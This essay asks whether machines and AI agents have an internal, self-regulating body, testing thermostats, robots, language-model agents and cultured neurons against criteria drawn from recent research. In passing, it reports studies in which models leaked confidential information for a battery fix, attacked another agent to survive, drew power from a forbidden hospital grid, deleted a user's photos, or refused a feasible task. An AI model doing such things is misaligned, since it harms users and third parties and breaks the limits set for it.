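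A more general doubt about the evidence is that animals may maintain themselves because of their evolutionary history rather than because embodiment requires it. Every undisputed example of an embodied mind is an animal, and every animal descends from organisms that kept themselves alive long enough to reproduce. Evolution had no other way to produce bodies. We would therefore find self-maintenance in all animals even if it contributed nothing to embodiment, just as we would find DNA.

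*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to state this doubt for consciousness. It distinguishes five levels of description: a system's behaviour, its computations, its internal causal structure, its organisation as an organism, and its relation to its environment. Theories of consciousness differ over which level is critical. If it is computation, being an organism is only one way to get the right computations. When Chandaria and colleagues apply their model to current language models, the credence in consciousness ranges from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on how they weight the levels and read the evidence. They warn that these figures illustrate how sensitive the answer is to such assumptions and are not an estimate. Seth is one of the paper's authors, so a person can find the biological view plausible and still treat the choice of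 level as open.

The historical doubt is a strong reply to anyone who argues only from the animals we know. It is weaker against Jonas and Di Paolo, who argue that self-maintenance matters because without it nothing is good or bad for the system itself. Their argument has some force on the question of whether a robot's needs are its own. But the dialysis patient is better evidence than the history or definition of life when we ask whether the robot regulates its internal condition, because her machine regulates without maintaining itself.

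## Applying the tests to particular systems

People have described thermostats, robots, chatbots and dishes of living neurons in bodily terms. Five questions help to show when such a description is more than a figure of speech:

1. What exactly is the system, and in which sense does someone claim that it is embodied?
2. Does an internal variable change what the system attends to, learns or chooses?
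3. How closely, and at what grain, does the variable's role match that of an animal's internal condition?
4. Is the regulated quantity a physical condition or a number in memory?
5. Does regulating it help to keep the system going?

The intervention test described earlier is the best way to answer the second question. A system that fails this test may still have a sensorimotor body. Two philosophers can agree on all five answers and still disagree about whether the system is embodied, because they care about different questions.

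### Machines that manage heat and charge

A thermostat does badly on these tests because it measures the temperature of the room, which is not part of the thermostat. The thermostat itself would work as well at 12 degrees as at 20. If the whole house counts as the system, the temperature is internal, and keeping it above freezing protects the pipes. But that temperature only switches the boiler on and off, and does not guide any attention, learning or choice.

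A laptop senses two of its own physical states, chip temperature and battery charge. It slows its processor when the chip is hot, which protects the chip. When the battery runs low, it dims the screen, and many laptops also postpone background jobs such as syncing files. Postponing these jobs slightly changes what the laptop does, not only how fast it does it.

The laptop's battery management still resembles hunger only very roughly. The laptop follows a few fixed rules, and a spreadsheet gives the same totals at 5 per cent charge as at 90. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) describes hunger, cold and fatigue as states that an organism infers to explain its internal signals, rather than reads directly. A laptop also has to estimate its charge from voltage and current, but it does very little with the estimate.

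A robot vacuum cleaner is a better case. When its charge falls, it stops cleaning, finds its dock, recharges and often resumes where it left off. The charge changes its goal and powers its motors and controller. Many of these robots also predict where each movement will take them and correct the prediction from their sensors, so they arguably have the sensorimotor model that Butlin and colleagues look for.

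A more capable controller does not necessarily make a system a better candidate for embodiment. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tests language models as controllers of a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot with a real battery and a charging dock. The model chooses commands such as driving, taking a photo, checking the battery and docking to carry out parts of a butter delivery. The best of the six models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40 per cent of its trials, while human operators with the same tools averaged 95 per cent.

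Those scores measure navigation and social understanding, not regulation. The robot began every trial with enough charge, and one task was an explicit instruction to go back and charge.

The researchers came closer to testing regulation when they let the battery run low, made the charger appear broken, and offered to fix it in return for confidential information from a laptop screen. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture of the screen. GPT-5 withheld the picture but gave the laptop's location. These responses don't establish that a need overrode a rule, because Sharrock and colleagues describe no matching requests made with a full battery, and they suggest that Claude may not have recognised the document as confidential. The vacuum cleaner's simple rule is better evidence of regulation than anything these more sophisticated controllers did.

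### Agents with a number for energy

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) built simulated agents whose reward is the fall in their own drive, following Keramati and Gutkin. In the simplest world, one agent has food and can eat it or pass it to a partner who cannot reach any. Each agent's energy is high or low, and the trial ends early if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

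An agent whose drive depended only on its own energy rarely passed food to its partner. Letting it observe the partner's energy did not make it share more. Sharing appeared only when the researchers added half of the partner's drive to the agent's own. This is good evidence that the energy variable, and not just information about energy, shapes the agent's learning and choices.

Yoshida and Man want their agents to be vulnerable, meaning that a poor internal state makes it harder to correct that state. In their most elaborate world, an agent loses 0.001 units of energy at each step and gains 0.1 from a meal, so a meal lasts 100 steps. If its energy falls below −0.7, it cannot move until its partner feeds it. This is serious for the agent within the simulation, but it doesn't affect the computer running the simulation. When an agent's energy falls below −1, the trial ends and the computer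 keeps running as before.

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) lists ways to make such a variable matter more. A designer could make an agent's energy affect how sharp its sensors are, how strong its actions are, how fast it learns or how much computation it gets, and could make some losses of ability permanent. Most of these changes would add detail to a simulated need. Rationing real computation would do more, because the agent would then regulate something it runs on, like the rationed program in the earlier controller example.

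Language models can respond to an energy level without any special training. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed models in a grid world where moving uses 2 units of energy, staying still uses 1, and an agent with none left dies. The prompt described the world and the available actions but included no instruction to survive. In one experiment, two agents started side by side with 20 units each and no food. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3 per cent of trials, while Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and shared its energy in 83.3 per cent.

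When the prompt called the situation a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 per cent, although the energy rules were the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials under either description. All the percentages are multiples of a sixth, so there may have been as few as six trials per condition, and GPT-4o's drop could be a difference of four trials. If the drop is real, GPT-4o was responding largely to the kind of story it seemed to be in, whereas a rat's hunger does not depend on how an experimenter describes its situation.

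Masumori and Ikegami suggest that training on human text gives models habits of reasoning about survival. That would explain the behaviour quite well, even if the model has nothing of its own to keep in range.

Other designers give the agent variables that persist from one turn to the next. Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, put four agents in a simulated power shortage, where any of them could draw from a forbidden grid that supplied hospitals and homes. They then added two variables, labelled "cortisol" and "endorphin" for convenience. Cortisol rises after a violation, and endorphin rises after cooperation. When a variable passes a threshold, the software adds a sentence to the model's input, for example that the agent feels guilt and has an impulse to correct its mistake.

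With these variables, Gemini 2.0 Flash's violation rate under scarcity fell from 69 to 15 per cent. To test whether the variables themselves caused the drop, Mohammadi and Yavari also put the same moral and emotional directions directly into the prompt. The table gives the average number of violations per simulation under scarcity.

| Method | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Directions in the prompt only | 8.5 | 20.8 |
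| "Cortisol" and "endorphin" | 8.2 | 6.9 |
| The same, with a memory of past guilt | 5.7 | 3.9 |

For Gemini, the variables without memory did hardly better than the prompt, and did worse when power was plentiful (4.8 violations against 2.7). For Qwen, they made a large difference when power was scarce. So a persistent variable can affect a model's choices by controlling when the model reads a certain sentence. But the agent doesn't need its "cortisol" to stay within any range to keep working. The variable is closer to a conscience than to a body, and calling it "cortisol" doesn't support the claim that the agent is embodied.

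Language-model agents do have one internal limit that affects their work, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once. Over a long task, instructions, notes and search results fill up this space, called the context. Xu, Li and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers*, found that four models were bad at estimating how much text they were holding, with typical errors of 43 to 84 per cent.

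VISTA gives the model a dashboard showing the size and age of each block of text and the space remaining. The model can move a block into storage and read it back later. If the context overflows, VISTA disables the ordinary tools until the model has made room. On 75 long tasks, Gemini 3 Flash solved 38 with the full system and 28 without the dashboard. The model stored blocks 255 times and retrieved them only 57 times without the dashboard, compared with 69 and 105 times with it.

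This is the most persuasive language-model case so far. The agent tracks an internal condition, adjusts its actions to keep that condition within a limit, and does worse at the task when it cannot see the reading. Xu and colleagues set the limit at 128,000 tokens (pieces of words), but every such model has some limit. A critic can fairly say that a full context is more like a lack of working space than a bodily need such as hunger.

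### What multimodal language models are said to lack

Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, argue that models which handle images as well as text need two kinds of embodiment. External embodiment consists of interactions with the world. Internal embodiment is "persistent modeling of an agent's own internal state", which in animals includes interoception and homeostasis. They use "internal embodiment" for something a system can have, whereas Stapleton uses it for a thesis about minds. Damasio is a co-author, and another co-author works at Google DeepMind, which helped fund the work.

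One argument against counting current models as embodied is that they have no built-in model of a body, no internal variables to keep stable, and no memory organised around bodily states. Information mostly flows one way, from the input through the model to an answer. By contrast, a person asked "Where is the salt?" at dinner takes into account her own position, her reach and what the speaker probably wants.

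Their main evidence comes from point-light displays, in which a dozen or so dots mark the joints of a human body. People immediately see a person in these displays, but Gemini 2.0 mistook one for a constellation. Later versions recognised the upright figure, but every model tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, failed when the picture was rotated 20 degrees. They also cite models' poor scores on tests of spatial reasoning and of acting in an environment.

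This is good evidence that the models of 2025 were bad at seeing bodies, but rather weak evidence that they needed internal regulation. Kadambi and colleagues acknowledge that existing tests cover only external embodiment. They link seeing bodies to internal regulation by arguing that people understand others' movements through expertise in their own. But that expertise is mostly in moving, and it is hard to see how a variable for hunger or heat would help a model recognise a tilted figure. Gemini also improved from one version to the next, and the paper does not describe any internal body behind the improvement.

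Their proposals are more useful than their diagnosis. They want models to have changing variables for energy, heat stress and arousal that affect what counts as rewarding, along with feedback from later stages of processing to earlier ones. They also propose three kinds of benchmark:

- Homeostatic tasks, in which a model has to keep simulated energy or temperature stable by resting or finding food, even when this conflicts with its assigned task.
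- Prosocial tasks, in which one agent's internal state affects another's, as in Yoshida and Man's experiments.
- Tests of self-monitoring.

The homeostatic tasks would be informative only with careful controls. Masumori and Ikegami had already run a similar test, telling agents to fetch treasure across deadly poison. GPT-4o complied in 33 per cent of trials, against 100 per cent when the path was safe, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 complied every time. A model could score well on such a task by reading about its energy and reasoning sensibly. Its score would then show how well it manages a described need, but not that it has the need.

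### Soft robots and living neurons

Kadambi and colleagues look to soft robotics for the machinery of internal embodiment. In 2022 Rob Shepherd's group at Cornell University built a soft four-legged robot with stretchable optical sensors. When something punctured a leg, the robot detected the damage, the material sealed itself in about a minute, and the robot adjusted its gait. In 2025 Eric Markvicka's group at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln described an artificial muscle that locates a puncture electrically and heats the spot until the plastic around it melts and reseals.

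The damage is physical in both machines, and repairing it helps keep them working. Only the Cornell robot also changes how it acts. The Nebraska muscle's repair is more like the clotting of a cut, which doesn't need the person's attention. Neither machine makes its own material, so both fall short of the self-production that stricter critics demand, but they do more to preserve themselves than a robot that only recharges.

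Cultured neurons raise almost the opposite problem. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues at Cortical Labs grew human and mouse neurons on electrode arrays, in cultures of about 800,000 cells, and connected them to a simplified game of Pong. Electrical signals indicated where the ball was, and the activity of some of the cells moved the paddle. The cells received predictable stimulation after a hit and unpredictable stimulation after a miss. Rallies became longer than in cultures without this feedback. The paper's title describes the neurons as "embodied in a simulated game-world". In 2025 the company began selling a version of the system with built-in life support.

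The title claims that the culture has a virtual sensorimotor body, which does not imply that it has an internal body. The culture gets the same warmth and nutrients however often it misses the ball, so the game does not affect its survival.

The cells do regulate themselves, however. In 1998 Gina Turrigiano and colleagues showed that when cultured neurons fire too little or too much, they adjust the strength of their connections, which tends to bring their firing back towards its usual rate. Firing rate is physical, it affects how the culture responds to signals, and extreme activity can kill neurons. In this respect the single cells resemble an animal's very closely, but the culture as a whole has little in common with a body, because its neurons have no gut, blood supply or limbs whose condition they could sense.

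### Verdicts

The table applies five accounts of embodiment to these cases. The verdicts follow from each account's criteria, not from published judgements by its defenders. The criterion in the last column is that a system must make many of its own parts. The table omits accounts that require a felt body because none of the evidence here could show whether a system has one.

| System | Coarse role, any quantity | Coarse role, with a quantity the system runs on or is made of | Fine-grained role (Stapleton) | Sensorimotor model (Butlin and colleagues) | Self-production |
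|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | no | no | no | no | no |
| Laptop | barely | barely | no | no | no |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | yes | yes | no | plausible | no |
| Yoshida and Man's agents | yes | no | no | not shown | no |
| Language model told its energy | doubtful | no | no | not shown | no |
| Agent with "cortisol" | doubtful | no | no | not shown | no |
| Agent that manages its context | yes, narrowly | disputed | no | not shown | no |
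| Cornell soft robot | yes | yes | closer, but doubtful | not shown | no |
| Cultured neurons | for firing rate only | for firing rate only | for cells, not for a body | plausible, in a game | cells, yes |

Accounts disagree most about the neurons. Someone who thinks that bodies must be alive and make their own parts has to consider the culture a stronger candidate for embodiment than any robot in the table. A functionalist will object that the culture's "behaviour" does not help maintain its condition, while the vacuum cleaner's does. The functionalist seems to have the stronger argument, for much the same reason that a kidney kept alive in a machine is not an embodied mind. Someone who thinks bodies must be alive can accept this argument and require regulation as well, but then neither the culture nor the vacuum cleaner qualifies. If Cortical Labs made the culture's supply of nutrients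 depend on its score in the game, its behaviour would affect its condition, and a functionalist would have to reconsider.

Functionalists disagree about whether Yoshida and Man's simulated agents have a stronger claim to embodiment than a robot vacuum cleaner. The agents' energy level shapes learning and choice more thoroughly than battery charge does in most vacuum cleaners, which follow a fixed rule. Functionalists who care about how richly a variable affects processing will favor the agents, while those who think a body is what a system depends on will favor the vacuum cleaner. More experiments on the agents would not settle this, because both sides already accept the results.

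For the context-managing agent, the dispute is over whether its context counts as internal. The context holds the text the agent is working on, so managing it seems more like organizing materials than regulating a body. But the context also holds the agent's plans and memories of the task, and losing part of it can make the agent forget what it was doing. On balance, "embodied" seems too strong, because the amount of text in the context limits what the agent can think about but is not a condition of the system that does the thinking. It is still a closer analogue of a bodily need than a number called "energy".

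### Common errors

Calling a variable "hunger" does not make it function as hunger. To check for this mistake, researchers can rename the variable, keep the rules the same and see whether the system's behavior changes. When Xu and colleagues reworded VISTA's instructions for storing text, or displayed the same information as a status board, the number of solved tasks hardly changed, but removing the information reduced it by ten. GPT-4o's attack rate, by contrast, seemed to depend heavily on the word "game".

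A need can also affect a system's behavior without being the system's own. In *CitySim* (2025), a simulation of city life, language-model agents with a needs module interrupt their plans to meet basic needs. Removing the module caused the largest drop in how human-like their activities and reactions to events appeared. But these are the needs of the imagined residents, and the software that simulates them does not need food.

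Telemetry and interoception can use identical sensors, but readings are only telemetry if disconnecting the sensor would leave every decision the same. *eMEM* (2026), a memory system for robots, records battery level, processor temperature and joint health alongside what the robot sees, so a search for memories near a steep ramp can also bring up the rapid loss of charge there. The paper relates this to work on interoception in the brain but calls the parallel motivational, not literal. That caution is right, because recording a drop in charge does not make the robot avoid the ramp.

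Putting a model inside a robot does not make the robot its body in any demanding sense. Sharrock and colleagues' *Butter-Bench* reports that, during development, a model drove the robot down a flight of stairs and began to avoid stairs only after the researchers told it that it was on wheels. Llama 4 Maverick refused to fetch butter because it had no arms, although its instructions explained that people would put things on its tray. A Gemini model trained specially for "embodied reasoning" averaged 27 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for the general model. A photograph of the machine is therefore not enough evidence of embodiment. Better evidence would be that the controller has learned what its particular chassis can do and detects when a wheel starts to stick.

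A model's reports of its feelings are poor evidence for or against regulation. While Sharrock and colleagues were developing their benchmark, the dock failed with the robot's battery at 19 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced pages of mock despair, including a therapy session for the robot and a musical about docking. The outburst is hard to attribute to the battery level, because the model's first, calm replies also gave the charge as 19 per cent. By the time of the musical, failed attempts and strange text had accumulated in the conversation. The researchers could not reproduce the outburst in newer models.

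*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) uses sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, to explain what a trustworthy report would need. A model might give the correct setting based on training text about such systems, but its answer counts as an accurate report only if the setting helps cause it. *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) draws on a distinction between a model of the world that an agent learns through its own sensing and movement, and general knowledge that need not come from any one agent's experience. Language can supply the general knowledge, including what people say about hunger and fatigue.

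A state can also affect a model's choices without appearing in its reports. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) used a "pain direction", a pattern in a model's internal activity that earlier researchers had linked to descriptions of pain. With this pattern added, Qwen2.5-32B chose to delete a user's photographs rather than turn on a desk lamp in 80 to 83 per cent of trials, compared with 16 to 29 per cent with a pattern for sadness. Yet the model did not name the added pain in any of 2,880 trials. The information was available, since a simple classifier could distinguish pain from sadness almost perfectly from the model's activity, and smaller models learned to report the state after extra training.

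Other experiments give more support to models' self-reports. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models have some ability to recognise concepts in their own activity, with Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 doing best on one of its tests. But even a perfectly accurate report would not show that the model regulates the state it reports. Ferrara added the pain pattern from outside, and nothing in the experiment required the model to keep it within a range.

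Finally, regulation done by a data centre does not count as the model's own. The building's pumps, fans and backup power keep the machines that run the model within safe limits. But if a cooling fault slows a server, a chatbot's answer arrives later but is otherwise unchanged. The chatbot does not start to prefer short answers or easier questions, and copies of the same model in other buildings are unaffected.

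People don't deliberately regulate their blood sugar either, but low blood sugar makes them irritable, distracted and interested in food, so the regulation and the thinking affect each other. Someone could instead claim that the data centre and the model together form one embodied system, but that claim is about the building, and it would need evidence that the building's condition changes what the model does. An engineer could create such a link by giving the model its server's temperature and letting it postpone heavy work when the server was hot. The model would then help regulate the hardware it runs on, and the five questions would have to be asked again.
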